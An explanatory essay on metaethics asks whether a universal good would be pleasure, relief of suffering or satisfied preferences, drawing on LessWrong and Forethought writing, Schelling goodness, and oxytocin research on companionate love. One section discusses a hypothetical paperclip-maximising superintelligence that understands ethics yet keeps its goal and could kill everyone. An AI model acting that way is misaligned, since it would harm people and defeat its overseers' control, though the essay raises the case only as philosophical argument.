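# What a universal good would consist of: pleasure, the relief of suffering, or the satisfaction of preferences

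## The question and the terms it needs

A convergent good is an account of what is good that intelligent beings with very different origins would reach and find motivating. Nobody knows whether there is one. Its content, meaning what is good according to the account, is a separate matter, and philosophers have long argued over the likely candidates. Epicurus, Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill held that pleasure is the only thing worth having for its own sake. Others have added knowledge, friendship or freedom to the list, or have replaced pleasure with getting what one wants. Most of that argument concerns human lives. The question about a convergent good is which of these candidates a mind with no human history would also arrive at.

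The question took this form in November 2025 on LessWrong, a discussion forum on rationality and artificial intelligence. Early that month, John Wentworth, who writes there about the theory of minds and agents, argued in *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025) that a person's values are whatever they yearn for when they imagine it, while "goodness" is the set of messages people spread about what others should value. A commenter challenged him with the case of a sadist who loves torturing animals but lives in a society that has taught him it is wrong. Wentworth replied that if nearly all humans enjoyed such torture, by their own values they should do a lot of it. He thought people resist this mostly because they want their own values to be the "One True Universal Good".

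Wentworth returned to the theme in *But You'd Like To Feel Companionate Love, Right? … Right?* (2025). Companionate love is warm, lasting attachment to a partner, friend or relative, as distinct from passionate love. Wentworth reported that he does not feel it and would not choose to, and he complained that people look desperately for a story in which their most precious values are the "True Convergent Goodness".

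A comment under the post took the phrase seriously. The commenter is almost certainly Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to the forum who writes on metaethics, the study of what values and moral claims are. When a reader asked the commenter a follow-up question, somebody else began their answer with "I am not Wei Dai, but". Dai wrote that if True Convergent Goodness exists, companionate love would not be among his top candidates for it. Companionate love seemed to him too parochial, because it is valued as a result of one species' particular history, and by only some of that species' members. His leading candidate was "something like" the maximisation of hedonic experiences, or making experience as pleasant as possible. Next came negative or negative-leaning utilitarianism, which puts suffering first or gives it extra weight. Preference utilitarianism was "a distant 3rd". He also gave "a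 lot of credence" to something nobody has thought of yet.

Dai gave an order and no numbers. The share he kept for the unknown has no rank in the order at all, and it could be larger than his credence in any of the views he named. Nor was he settled on what his own favourite amounts to. He attached five uncertainties to it:

1. There are unsolved problems about consciousness and qualia, the felt qualities of experience.
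2. It is unclear how to define, measure or compare how pleasant experiences are.
3. The good might be selfish or altruistic, a choice that brings in personal identity and population ethics (how to value outcomes in which different numbers of people exist).
4. The experience may or may not need to be real in some sense, so that a life inside a machine that simulates a good life might not count.
5. Variety may matter, or it may be best to fill the universe with copies of one perfect experience.

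He added to the last of these that if variety does belong to the convergent good, companionate love might get back in indirectly.

### What the candidates say

Each candidate is a claim about intrinsic value, the value a thing has for its own sake and not for what it leads to. Heathwood (2010), in *Welfare*, illustrates the difference with psychologists' and economists' advice to marry, exercise, and keep in touch with friends. The advice may be good, but if those things are good for people because of their effects, it doesn't tell us which effects are worth having. A full justification of any instrumental value, the value a thing has as a means, must eventually appeal to something of intrinsic value.

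Heathwood also distinguishes what is good for a person from what is good, period. Perhaps some people deserve to be badly off, so that what makes their lives worse makes the world better. A beautiful object that nobody will ever see might also be a good thing to have in the universe. Welfarism denies both possibilities, since it holds that a situation is good only because it contains something good for someone. Dai's three candidates are all welfarist. Each combines a theory of what is good for an individual with a rule for adding up that good across individuals, and his third uncertainty shows that he had not settled on the rule.

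Hedonism is the view that pleasant experience is the only intrinsic good and unpleasant experience the only intrinsic bad. In the simplest version, as Heathwood describes it, the value of an episode of pleasure or pain depends on its intensity and duration, and the value of a life is its balance of pleasure over pain. On this view, knowledge and friendship are valuable only as causes of pleasure, so they are worthless to the rare person who gets no pleasure from them.

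Negative utilitarianism holds that only reducing suffering matters, or that reducing it always comes first. Negative-leaning utilitarianism also counts happiness but gives suffering more weight. Preference utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences taken together. A preference is satisfied when what the person wants comes about, whether or not the person then feels satisfied. Heathwood stresses that the feeling of satisfaction has value only if the person wants that too.

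Pleasure, the relief of suffering, and the satisfaction of preferences can favor different choices. Suppose a man's wife has died and his doctor offers him two medicines. One is a sedative that dulls all feeling. The other greatly lifts his mood but causes spells of nausea. He would rather take neither, because he wants to mourn her with a clear head. His choice affects nobody else. The figures for pleasure and suffering are invented.

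| Option | Pleasure | Suffering | Balance | Does he get what he wants? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No medicine | 4 | 6 | −2 | Yes |
| Sedative | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Mood-lifting drug | 9 | 2 | 7 | No |

Under hedonism, the mood-lifting drug is the best option because it has the best balance of pleasure over suffering. Under negative utilitarianism, the sedative is best because it is the only option with no suffering. Under preference utilitarianism, he should be left alone. Under the negative-leaning view, the answer depends on how much weight suffering gets. If each unit of suffering counts for w units of pleasure, the mood-lifting drug scores 9 − 2w and the sedative scores 0, so the sedative scores higher when w is above 4.5.

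The Effective Altruism Forum essay *some implications of radical empathy* points out that grief is about the person who has died, so medicating it away does nothing to satisfy the mourner's wish that she were alive. The essay allows that matters change if the mourner has a separate preference about the grief itself. The widower in the example does have one, and he wants to feel the grief. If he had wanted above all to be rid of it, the preference view would have recommended medication, as the other views do.

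The candidates conflict less than this in ordinary life. Hedonists and preference theorists both want people to be healthy, though neither thinks health intrinsically good. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether future people will come to agree about ethics, warns against reading much into such agreement, because health, wealth and autonomy serve almost any goal. Once people have enough of these and can shape lives in much finer detail, a life built for maximum pleasure might become undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, and a preference theorist might count that as a change for the worse. The three views' support for many of the same policies today is therefore weak evidence that it would not matter which of them turned out to be the convergent good.

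### Existence, content and motivation

Dai's comment is about what a universal good would consist of. Two other questions are closely related, and replies in the same thread moved between them. One reader could see where the "Convergent" part might come from but asked where Dai got his hope for the "True" part. That question challenges whether there is a good that beings would be right to agree on, but it doesn't affect the ranking.

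In its essay, Forethought distinguishes convergence that is widespread (most people with power reach the view), accurate (the view is correct) and motivational (they care enough to act on it). Any of the three can fail while the others hold. For example, everyone might agree on a mistaken view, or see what is best and not change what they do. Forethought argues against expecting all three together, even under reasonably good conditions.

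The motivational part comes in two kinds. Two people may both give to the poor and believe that this is the best thing to do. On learning that something else is better, one would switch to it and the other would go on giving. Philosophers say that the first wants to do good *de dicto*, meaning whatever the good turns out to be, and the second only *de re*, meaning that he wants the particular thing. Forethought has *de dicto* motivation in mind, and so must anyone who expects beings with different starting points to end up pursuing the same thing, because beings with *de re* motives would keep the aims they began with.

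Not everyone thinks a moral fact has to motivate those who recognize it. In the comments on *Reminder: Morality is unsolved*, a post from the same forum, one participant in an exchange with Dai called moral motivation a separate issue. He would count something as a moral fact as long as intelligent reasoners agreed that it was the altruistic answer, even if some of them had no interest in acting on it. That position is coherent, but a fact that met only this standard would not be a convergent good, which has to motivate the beings that discover it.

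### Six ways things might stand

More than a decade before the exchange about love, Dai had set out the options on existence in *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* (2014). He did not choose between them. In brief:

1. There are facts about what preferences one should have. Species that build intergalactic civilisations tend to discover them, and so most intelligent beings end up with similar preferences.
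2. There are facts about what everyone should value, and most intelligent beings have a part of the mind that can discover these facts and find them motivating. That part does not have full control, so beings end up with shared moral values alongside idiosyncratic ones.
3. There are no facts about what everyone should value, but there are facts about how to turn emotions, drives and fuzzy intuitions into consistent preferences.
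4. Those facts do not exist either. Still, each person who reflects for long enough would settle on one stable set of preferences.
5. Reflection does not settle. Where a person ends up may depend on the order in which the arguments came, or on a cup of coffee beforehand.
6. There are no normative facts at all, not even about what is rational.

Only the first two allow a universal good to have the same content for every being. Under the third, beings could all follow the same correct procedure and still get different results, because the procedure works on the drives each one started with. Under the fourth, there is stability within one person but not between people, and under the fifth there is neither. Under the sixth, there is no standard by which anyone could be getting it right.

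The first two alternatives differ in how strongly a universal good would govern behavior. Dai's academic label for the first is "realist + internalist": there are moral facts, and grasping them is enough to motivate anyone. He calls the second "realist + externalist", since the motivation moral facts provide there has to compete with everything else a being wants. One commenter rejected internalism outright. He argued that the idea of a fact that would motivate every possible mind mistakes the pull certain facts have on humans for a property of the facts themselves. He also thought the second alternative was a weaker form of internalism, because it too assumes that most minds have a part that responds to moral facts. If he is right, both alternatives that could supply a convergent good rest on a claim about minds in general. There is little direct evidence for that claim, because human minds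 are the only ones anybody has examined closely on this point.

Agreement among humans would not be enough to make a good universal. On Dai's reading, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, holds that there are moral facts about what every intelligence should value, but that only humans are likely to discover them and be moved by them. Although this view includes moral facts, Dai classes it under the third alternative, or perhaps the fourth, because the common morality it describes would not extend beyond humanity.

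Commenters on the list found a gap in it. The first alternative combines two claims, that most beings share similar preferences and that moral facts explain why, but the first could be true without the second. Evolution might push unrelated species towards the same preferences, or the conditions under which any intelligent being can come to exist might favour some preferences over others. Dai set aside another possible route to agreement, in which beings with different values merge them in a grand bargain, because he was asking what one should value rather than how to compromise. So the claim that only two alternatives leave room for shared content holds only for agreement that rests on moral facts. Agreement with some other cause could exist under the remaining four.

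Accepting one of the first two alternatives does not settle what the good consists of either. The person who wrote "I am not Wei Dai" in the November thread held a position close to the second. He expected most intelligent beings to converge on which capabilities to cultivate, and on one of a few answers to large ethical questions such as whether to settle the universe without regard for alien life. He put pleasure among the idiosyncratic details. He and Dai could therefore agree that there is a convergent good but disagree about whether it includes pleasure, Dai's first choice.

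### Reasoning on a condition one doubts

Dai's ranking begins with "Conditional on", and the phrase has an exact meaning. A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. A conditional credence is the credence one gives to a claim on the supposition that another claim is true. Let C stand for "there is a convergent good" and H for "its content is pleasant experience". Then, provided that P(C) is above zero,

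P(H | C) = P(H and C) / P(C).

One reader might give C a credence of 0.5 and H and C together 0.2, while a second gives them 0.05 and 0.02. The second reader is a tenth as confident that a convergent good exists, but both have a conditional credence of 0.4 that it consists of pleasant experience if it does exist. They agree about its content, though they might never discover this by arguing about whether moral facts exist.

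A sceptic can therefore have a reasoned view about the ranking. Wentworth, for example, thinks the search for a universal good is mostly wishful, and Dai at least takes the possibility seriously, but neither expects companionate love to be part of one. A sceptic may also have a practical reason to ask what objective moral truths would be, even if he thinks they are unlikely to exist. In *Please, Don’t Roll Your Own Metaethics* (2025), Dai warns against building anything important, such as an AI system, on a single theory of what values are. He argues that if there are objective moral truths, aligning an AI to human values misses the point, and the AI should instead be able to find those truths and follow them. If there are none, designing an AI to do that would be disastrous.

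The formula gives no result for a reader whose credence in C is exactly zero, and some people do consider moral facts unintelligible rather than just improbable. In the exchange under *Reminder*, the participant who set motivation aside took this view of "nonnatural" moral facts, meaning those that cannot be explained in nonmoral terms. But he was open to moral facts that could be tested, and he suggested asking whether intelligent evolved minds would be receptive to discovering them. The definition of a convergent good includes a test of that kind, so a reader can reject nonnatural moral facts and still find the supposition clear enough to reason from.

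Supposing that C is true also affects which candidates are plausible. If beings with very different origins would all reach the same account of the good, that counts against anything that depends on a mammal's upbringing or a particular body chemistry. A person may be sure that friendship is good for its own sake and still think it a poor candidate for the convergent good. So someone's ranking under this condition can differ from their ordinary moral opinions, and showing that something is valuable in human life is not enough to place it near the top.

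## How the route to agreement shapes what is agreed on

If beings with very different origins came to share one account of the good, the reason they agreed would affect what that account is likely to contain. Astronomers in two countries agree about the distance to the Moon because both have measured it, and a different figure would have been a mistake. Drivers in one country agree on which side of the road to use because each needs to match the others, though either side would have worked as well.

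Agreement about the good could arise through insight into moral facts, reflection under ideal conditions, evolutionary selection, or attempts to coordinate. A candidate that is likely to be agreed on by one route may be unlikely to be agreed on by another.

### Insight into moral facts

This route starts with beings who can reason and have some access to moral facts, through argument or experience. Each investigates and corrects its errors, as mathematicians do, until its starting point no longer affects its conclusions. The process favours content that any mind could recognise.

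Forethought suggests two features of the world that could lead different beings to the same view. The arguments for the correct view might be much stronger than the arguments for its rivals. Or the value of a good experience might be present in the experience itself, so that having it inclines one to believe it is good. The second would support hedonism more than the other candidates.

It is unclear whether anyone has had such an insight. In *Dialogue*, a forum exchange on whether there is a "natural abstraction" of good, the sceptical side holds that nobody has found one. A natural abstraction is a concept, such as "tree" or "pressure", that many kinds of mind would form because the world makes it useful. According to the sceptic, moral intuitions and moral systems fail badly outside the situations people regularly meet. This claim is about what humans and language models have discovered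 so far, so there could still be something to find.

Moral insight may also fail to motivate action. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung considers a machine that is far more intelligent than any human and whose only final goal is to make paperclips. It might write excellent ethics papers and know exactly what it ought to do. But it would have no motive to replace its goal with a better one, because that would lead to fewer paperclips.

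Internalism holds that anyone who sincerely makes a moral judgement is motivated by it. The mathematician Olle Häggström has argued that if internalism is true, and there are objective moral truths that a mind can know, then a superintelligence would have to be moral. Dung answers that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. A professor of ethics might give good advice and feel no pull to follow it. Internalists don't deny that such people exist, but they say she is not sincerely making moral judgements when she uses the word "ought". So even if internalism is true, a machine could say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone.

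Few specialists hold the combination of views that the argument needs. Dung cites a 2020 survey of metaethicists in which about 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung adds that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower.

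The paperclip case shows that insight need not motivate every possible mind, but it doesn't show how the typical mind would respond. People, for instance, do seem to revise their final goals after thinking about them. Dung replies that humans' truly final goals may be drives such as the need for food and oxygen, which nobody revises, or that humans differ from machines whose goals come from an external reward signal. On the second reply, moral facts might still motivate evolved minds even if they don't motivate some artificial ones.

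### Idealised reflection

Reflection starts from the desires and intuitions a person already has. It adds full information, removes inconsistencies and lets the person think as well as anyone could. If everyone ended up with the same desires, there would be a shared good, made up of whatever survived this criticism regardless of the desires and intuitions each person started with.

Michael Smith defended a view of this kind in his book *The Moral Problem* (1994). Hubin explains the distinction it depends on in *Converging on values*. A person's motivating reasons come from their actual desires, while their normative reasons come from what a fully rational version of them would want them to do. A smoker may have a motivating reason to light a cigarette even though his fully rational self would want him to put the packet away.

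Smith thought this could reconcile the objectivity of moral claims with their power to motivate, but only if everyone's rational selves agree. In *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, Sobel (1999) argues that Smith failed to adequately justify two claims in the book. The first is that claims about normative reasons can be true only if the desires of fully rational creatures would converge. The second is that we have grounds for some confidence that they would.

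Smith's condition requires all fully rational people to agree. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* tests this requirement with the philosopher Gilbert Harman's example of a successful criminal who sees no reason not to harm people outside his own organisation. If the criminal could be fully rational and still not care about outsiders, the condition would fail and there would be no moral facts of the kind Smith described. The paper finds Smith's response to the case inadequate.

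In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) says that his earlier book was wrong about what makes a desire for something for its own sake open to rational criticism. He now looks for a better answer in the nature of agency. In work from the 2010s he had proposed that any ideal agent would want to help others have and use their rational capacities, and not to interfere with them. If that is right, ideal agents would agree on protecting agents, which is closer to respecting people's choices than to maximising pleasure.

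In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit thought that people who knew the relevant facts, shared the same concepts, reflected carefully and were free of distorting influences would come to have similar normative beliefs, whereas Smith's claim was about desires. People could share the beliefs Parfit described without all being motivated by them, but a convergent good has to motivate.

Parfit also argued that the best versions of consequentialism, Kantian ethics and contractualism agree about which acts are wrong. But they may still disagree about why. All three would forbid torturing a prisoner for fun. A consequentialist objects to the suffering it causes, a Kantian to using a person merely as a means, and a contractualist to acting on a principle that someone could reasonably reject. Only the consequentialist explains the wrongness entirely by the suffering. So even if Parfit is right that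 the three agree about which acts are wrong, the question of what is good for its own sake remains open.

### Evolutionary selection

Selection acts on groups that hold different values and pass them on. Those whose values help them survive and grow come to make up more of the population, even if nobody changes their mind. Forethought gives patience as an example. People who care about everyone, including those not yet born, have a reason to invest money that others would spend, and perhaps to have more children. Their share of the world's wealth then tends to rise.

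This can take a long time. Suppose patient altruists start with 1% of all wealth, which grows at 3% a year while everyone else's grows at 2% (the figures are invented). They own half of it after t years, where

(1/99) × (1.03/1.02)^t = 1,

which gives a t of about 470. If some group makes lasting decisions about the future well before then, selection has no time to work.

Patience is also compatible with many aims. A man who wants 2,000 years of bliss for himself twice as much as he wants 1,000 has the same reason to save as the altruist. Forethought adds that discounting the future might be correct, in which case selection for patience would spread a mistake.

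This route favours whatever helps a civilisation last. Forethought lists some things that almost any long-term plan would produce, including knowledge, complex systems, feats of engineering and satisfied preferences, and allows that some of them may be good in themselves. The route favours pleasure less. Pleasure and pain steer animals towards what helped their ancestors, so selection may favour having both, but that is no reason to expect a civilisation to make experience as pleasant as possible. A population devoted to bliss would probably lose ground to one that spent the same resources on growth.

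The case that selection tracks moral facts is weaker than the case that it tracks physical ones. Under *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, one commenter wondered how evolution might "elicit" normative facts, and another answered that it would do so in the same way as it elicits physical facts. But an animal that misjudges the width of a ravine falls in because it got a physical fact wrong. A group that approves of theft among its members may suffer from the thefts, but it would lose just as much whether or not there were a moral fact about stealing.

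### Coordination and Schelling goodness

Two people have agreed to meet in Paris tomorrow during the day but have not set a time or place, and the phone network has failed. Each knows that the other knows this. They will probably both go to the Eiffel Tower at noon, because that is the time and place each would most expect the other to choose. Such a choice is called a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling.

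Critch (2026), in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, applies the idea to moral verdicts. For a population P and a question Q with a fixed set of answers, Critch defines S(P, Q) as the question of which answer would be most common if the members of P replied separately, with common knowledge that they were all trying to give the most common answer. In the "cosmic" version, P includes every plausible kind of intelligent civilisation. Something is Schelling-good if "good" would be the most common answer. Critch distinguishes being Schelling-good from being good.

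Critch's main example is stealing, which he defines roughly as taking resources across an agent's boundaries, without permission, in a way that upsets expectations about who controls what. It is easy to see why a civilisation would condemn this, since anything that makes plans or keeps stores needs some resources to stay where it left them. A civilisation that approved of stealing is much harder to imagine, because its members would have to put so much effort into guarding what they had. Critch thinks diverse beings would notice this difference and expect others to notice it too, so "bad" would be the obvious answer even for those who steal. By a similar argument, he concludes that trade benefiting both sides is Schelling-good.

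These verdicts apply when other things are equal. "Stealing is bad" means that theft counts against a plan, but the plan may still be worth carrying out. People also don't have to live by the answer. Critch recalls that in communities where he grew up, everyone would have named "premarital sex is bad" as the expected reply, though most people there were having premarital sex.

The route favours simple rules about how agents treat each other. Critch is most confident that lying, stealing and killing are bad and that honesty and healing are good. He is less confident where a question depends on the biology of one species. He speculates that punishing a man for a loving sexual relationship with another man is cosmically Schelling-bad, but this is harder to argue because it involves love, sex and maleness. Questions of intrinsic value are also difficult for the method. Critch starts from asymmetries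 in what helps a civilisation cooperate or survive. "Pleasant experience is good for its own sake" is simple to state, but its truth would not obviously help a civilisation do either. He still speculates that it is Schelling-good to acknowledge that AI systems might have experiences with intrinsic moral value, though he is less confident of this than he is about killing.

Simple arguments can mislead as well. In one of Critch's examples, 10% of the population call something good for a reason that is easy to understand, 20% call it bad for a reason that is easy to understand, and 70% call it good for a reason that is hard to understand. A being that knew only the easy reasons would guess "bad", though 80% call it good.

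Commenters objected to how Critch frames the question. One said that a civilisation happy to rob outsiders would find "stealing" an unnatural category, and that splitting the question in two might reveal wide agreement that stealing from the in-group is bad and stealing from the out-group is good. Critch answered that groups belong to larger systems, and that theft between groups damages those systems just as theft within a group damages the group. This reply works for groups that gain from a shared system. Another commenter asked about stealing from civilisations the thief has no causal contact with, where it is less clear what the thief would lose.

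The choice of population is just as contestable. The first commenter thought Critch's standard was success at being a civilisation like ours. Weighting beings by the resources they command might make bacteria, and lone agents that had consumed their home planets, count for much more. As a partial remedy, Critch's essay proposes asking the members of a chosen population which population they would choose, averaging their answers, and repeating. He gives his clearest example, "stealing is bad", a better than 50% chance of holding up under this process.

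Someone who runs coding agents, AI programs that write software, raised a further objection. He routinely shuts them down and reclaims their resources. A civilisation of such agents, all serving one aim, might never think of stealing as a moral issue, so he doubted that everyone would be trying to agree on the same questions. Critch replied that he had only stipulated the shared attempt as part of a thought experiment. That protects his definition, but if a question means little to many beings, the answer they would give in a guessing game is poor evidence of what they value.

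### Why a bargain does not count

In *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, Wei Dai leaves bargains out because he is asking what one should value. He names one kind, a "grand acausal bargain", in which beings that cannot communicate work out what the others would accept and act on it.

An example from Forethought shows why the exclusion makes sense. Suppose one group cares only about bliss and another cares mainly about wisdom. They might agree to build a society whose members are very blissful and very wise. Each group would accept the deal because of what it already valued, without having learned anything about what is good. The terms would also depend on which group had more power and on what would happen if talks failed, but a fact about what one should value, if there is one, should not depend on those things.

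Bargains and similar forms of cooperation could still decide what gets built. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes many agents who have different private goals but share one common goal, and whose choices are correlated. When one agent moves a dollar from her private goal to the common one, the others do the same, so she gets much more of the common good than her dollar alone would buy. Agents who care only weakly about the common good might then spend nearly everything on it. What the common good consists of could therefore matter more than how highly people rank it.

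Schelling goodness is about cooperation, as a bargain is, but it differs from a bargain because nobody gives anything up. A being could name every Schelling answer correctly while valuing something else.

### Forethought's argument against convergence

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* assumes that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. It argues that most people with power are unlikely to find the correct moral view and act on it, whether or not moral realism is true.

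If realism is true, the correct view may well be far from what people now want, and even alien to them. If moral judgement does not have to motivate, people could accept that view and ignore it, as many do who believe they should give more to charity. Internalists think moral judgement necessarily motivates, but even then people could protect themselves by not finding out which view is correct. Clarke-Doane (2026) goes further in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, arguing that even if we know many mind-independent truths about what we ought to do, that knowledge does not settle what to do.

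If realism is false, there is less distance between morality and what people want, but people want different things. A subjectivist, who thinks that what is right for a person depends on that person's own attitudes, may appeal to what each would want after ideal reflection. Forethought replies that there are too many free parameters, questions that nothing in the process forces everyone to answer alike. Some concern the process itself:

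- how to resolve conflicts among one's own preferences
- how much weight to give to intuitions and how much to simplicity
- which arguments count as persuasive
- how far one is willing to move from where one began

Other disagreements concern what is good. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would need to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best, and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. Non-utilitarians would also have to agree on which theory of welfare is right, what else has value, and how to trade one good against another.

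The present agreement between hedonists and preference theorists hides how much this matters, and Forethought expects that agreement to break down. In an example with invented figures, the first 10 units of resources spent on a life buy health, which is worth 10 points for pleasure and 10 for satisfied preferences. Each further unit buys one point of either, but not both. With 10 units to spend, the two theories recommend the same life. With 100 units, the hedonist's best life scores 100 for pleasure and 10 for preferences, and the preference theorist's best life has the scores reversed.

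The first step in the realist half of the argument is open to doubt, because moral facts could be demanding without being alien to people. If the good is pleasure, nearly everyone already wants some of it, though they might resist producing it for strangers. Forethought itself describes a combination of views on which self-interest would lead people towards the good: goodness is a property of experiences, people notice it when they have those experiences, and the best outcome contains the most of it. But it warns that the best experiences might be impossible to have while remaining human.

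Deliberate ignorance is also harder to keep up than the argument implies. A person can avoid a lecture about charity because he has a fair idea of what the speaker will say, but an alien truth would be harder to avoid because nobody could recognise the evidence for it in advance. Forethought allows that internalism would make agreement more likely to motivate, but Dung's account of internalism removes that reassurance. The realist half gives good reason to doubt that moral knowledge would guarantee moral behaviour, but less reason to think that the correct view would seem alien.

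The antirealist half is stronger, but it concerns a more demanding kind of agreement than the question about content requires. Two civilisations that both valued pleasant experience above all else would agree in an important way about the content of the good, even if they built different brains to produce it. By Forethought's standard they would still fail to converge, because each might see the other's future as mostly wasted. The free parameters are therefore a serious objection to agreement on exactly what to build, but a weaker one to agreement on a broad candidate such as hedonism.

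Forethought also compares reflection partly to a random walk. People who each walk ten metres from the same spot are still close together, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart. This holds only if nothing pulls them in a common direction. Selection or coordination might do that even if there were no moral facts, though they would pull people towards patience or rules against theft, and not obviously towards pleasure.

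Forethought also concludes that if shared human preferences are too weak to bring humans together, humans are unlikely to converge with one another while aliens and AIs do not. More likely, there would be almost no convergence, or it would extend well beyond humanity. So if there is a convergent good, the convergence is probably caused by something that affects minds in general.

### Whether agreement would make the view true

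Pressure can lead people to agree. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the United States government pressed it to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Forethought uses the case to show how outward conformity can turn into sincere belief. It adds that modern people are bound to see history as progress towards their own values, since that history produced those values. Civilisations across a galaxy might come to agree for similarly poor reasons.

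One realist answer is to rule out a gap between agreement and truth by definition. On Smith's 1994 theory, what a person has reason to do is what all fully rational agents would want for that person, so those agents could not agree and be wrong. But this answer works only for agreement under ideal conditions, and Sobel doubts whether such agreement would occur.

A better reply treats agreement as evidence. Let V stand for "this view of the good is correct" and A for "beings with different origins agree on it". Bayes' rule gives

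odds of V after learning A = odds of V before × P(A | V) / P(A | not V).

Suppose the odds that the view is correct start even. If the beings reached it by insight, the probability that they would agree might be 0.6 when the view is correct and 0.1 when it is not, so their agreement raises the odds to 6 to 1. If selection produced the agreement, the probability might be 0.6 in both cases, and the odds stay even. A debunking argument works this way, by trying to show that the cause of a belief would have produced it whether or not it was true.

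The realist can therefore accept that agreement doesn't make a view true and still say that some agreement would be hard to explain if the view were false. The best evidence would be agreement on a view that had not helped any of the beings survive or cooperate. Even then, selection would be hard to rule out completely, because only civilisations that had survived could be asked.

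## Why companionate love looks too parochial

Social psychologists usually divide love between partners into passionate and companionate love. Passionate love is intense and preoccupying, and it tends to come early in a romance. Elaine Hatfield and Ellen Berscheid, who helped make the distinction standard in the 1970s, described companionate love as affection for the people with whom our lives are deeply entwined. A survey of theories of romantic love in Scientific American calls this distinction the old school model. In the usual biological account, given in an article from Harvard, the obsessive phase fades during the first year, then levels of the hormone oxytocin rise and a more settled attachment develops.

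Companionate love is the last thing many people would give up. Wei Dai calls it parochial because of the history of our species and the variation among its members. John Wentworth's account of himself is mainly relevant to the variation.

### Wentworth's refusal

In *How I Learned That I Don't Feel Companionate Love*, Wentworth says he was puzzled that many couples he knew seemed happy in relationships that looked awful to him. When he asked what they got out of them, the top answer was "intimacy", which he had always taken to mean a bundle of practical benefits. Then a reader, Caleb Biddulph, suggested that Wentworth might not feel companionate love, and described how it feels in the body. Wentworth did not recognise the description, though he does get crushes. Other facts fitted the suggestion too. As a child he had not reacted to the deaths of pets in the usual way, and his partner of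 ten years had sometimes wondered aloud whether he loved as other people do.

He suspected a fault in his oxytocin signalling and had his genome sequenced. Oxytocin affects a cell by binding to a receptor, a protein 389 amino acids long. One of his two copies of the receptor gene lacks a single base pair at a point 42 amino acids from the start. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so the deletion garbles everything that follows. His other copy could still be enough. He also has some smaller changes, a couple of which software predicted would damage the protein, but standard sequencing does not show which copy they are on. He had his parents sequenced to find out. One parent had the deletion, but both had the smaller changes, so he still could not tell.

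A commenter drew the less favourable conclusion that if both parents carry the smaller changes and neither lacks the feeling, the changes probably do little harm. Wentworth remains "pretty confident" that his signalling is weak or absent, though he says this confidence rests on his experience as well as the genes.

Readers told him that he would surely choose to feel love if he could. In *But You'd Like To Feel Companionate Love, Right? … Right?* he imagines a button that would give him normal oxytocin receptors. He says he would regard it much as he regards a syringe of heroin, which might be interesting to try but gives people a big new thing to pursue at the expense of their older values. He thinks oxytocin does the same, because affection is strongly rewarding and most people can find it more easily than they can achieve anything ambitious. In an earlier exchange he gave the example of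 parenthood, which he thinks takes over people's lives for a decade or more. The father of a nine-month-old boy replied that he had made some compromises but cared about his other goals as much as before.

Wentworth does not want other people to give up love. He expects that losing it would leave them depressed, and he distinguishes this from never having had it. His argument requires only that a person can lack the feeling, consider how it affects people who have it, and not want to acquire it. He is judging by his present values, so a better informed version of him might choose to acquire it.

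### Oxytocin, voles and pair bonds

The belief that attachment depends on the oxytocin receptor comes in large part from studies of prairie voles, rodents from the American Midwest that pair for life. In the 1990s, researchers gave voles drugs that kept oxytocin from binding to its receptor, and the animals failed to form pairs. Devanand Manoli, Nirao Shah and their colleagues later used gene editing to breed voles with no working receptor. Marks (2023) reports in *Fresh Questions About Oxytocin as the ‘Love Hormone’ Behind Pair Bonding* that these voles paired as readily as ordinary ones. Partners huddled together and rejected strangers, and both parents looked after the pups. Half of the females nursed their young to weaning, although textbooks treat oxytocin as essential for releasing milk.

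The earlier drugs may have misled people by spreading to other parts of the brain or affecting the wrong cells, as Goldman (2023), in *Looking for love in all the wrong hormones*, explains. He lists several ways to read the new result:

- Oxytocin may not be essential to attachment.
- An animal that never had the receptor may develop other brain circuits that do the same job.
- Oxytocin may also act through a receptor that nobody has identified.
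- A related hormone, such as vasopressin, may be responsible for the bond.

All of these cast doubt on Wentworth's explanation. Like the voles, he would have lacked working receptors from the start, so if they could compensate, he might have been able to as well.

The receptor may still matter. *Oxytocin receptor controls promiscuity and development in prairie voles*, a later study, links partner preference to the receptor gene's activity in two brain regions. Its reviewers called the evidence solid but wanted a larger sample. The connection looks weak in humans. Wright (2011), in *Measuring monogamy*, judged it "subtle at best" based on a study of romantic relationships.

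The vole results concern behaviour, and nobody knows what a huddling vole feels. A person could also keep up a long relationship without the warmth that usually goes with it, as Wentworth says he did for ten years. So the experiment weakens his account of the cause but not his report of what he feels. The argument that love is parochial doesn't depend on oxytocin. Attachment in mammals may be harder to break if several biological mechanisms support it, but it is still a product of mammalian history.

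Pairing is uncommon even among mammals. By the usual estimates, fewer than one mammal species in ten lives in pairs, compared with around nine bird species in ten. Birds and mammals evolved the habit separately, which suggests that it is not peculiar to one lineage. But many of the species that pair face the same problem of raising helpless young, and sharing a nest is better evidence of cooperation than of affection. The figures also leave out friendship and the bond between parent and child.

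Companionate love may come from that last bond. *Love, lust, and physical intimacy* (2025) argues that romantic attachment probably reuses biological machinery that first bonded mothers to their offspring. If so, a species whose eggs drift away in the sea would have no such machinery to reuse. It might become intelligent and cooperative in some other way without ever feeling anything like love.

### From the hive bees to a test

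Charles Darwin described a case of this kind in *The Descent of Man, and Selection in Relation to Sex* (1871). Different animals have some sense of beauty but admire very different things, and he thought a sense of right and wrong could vary in the same way. If humans grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would interfere. These people would have a conscience, and following it would mean doing this.

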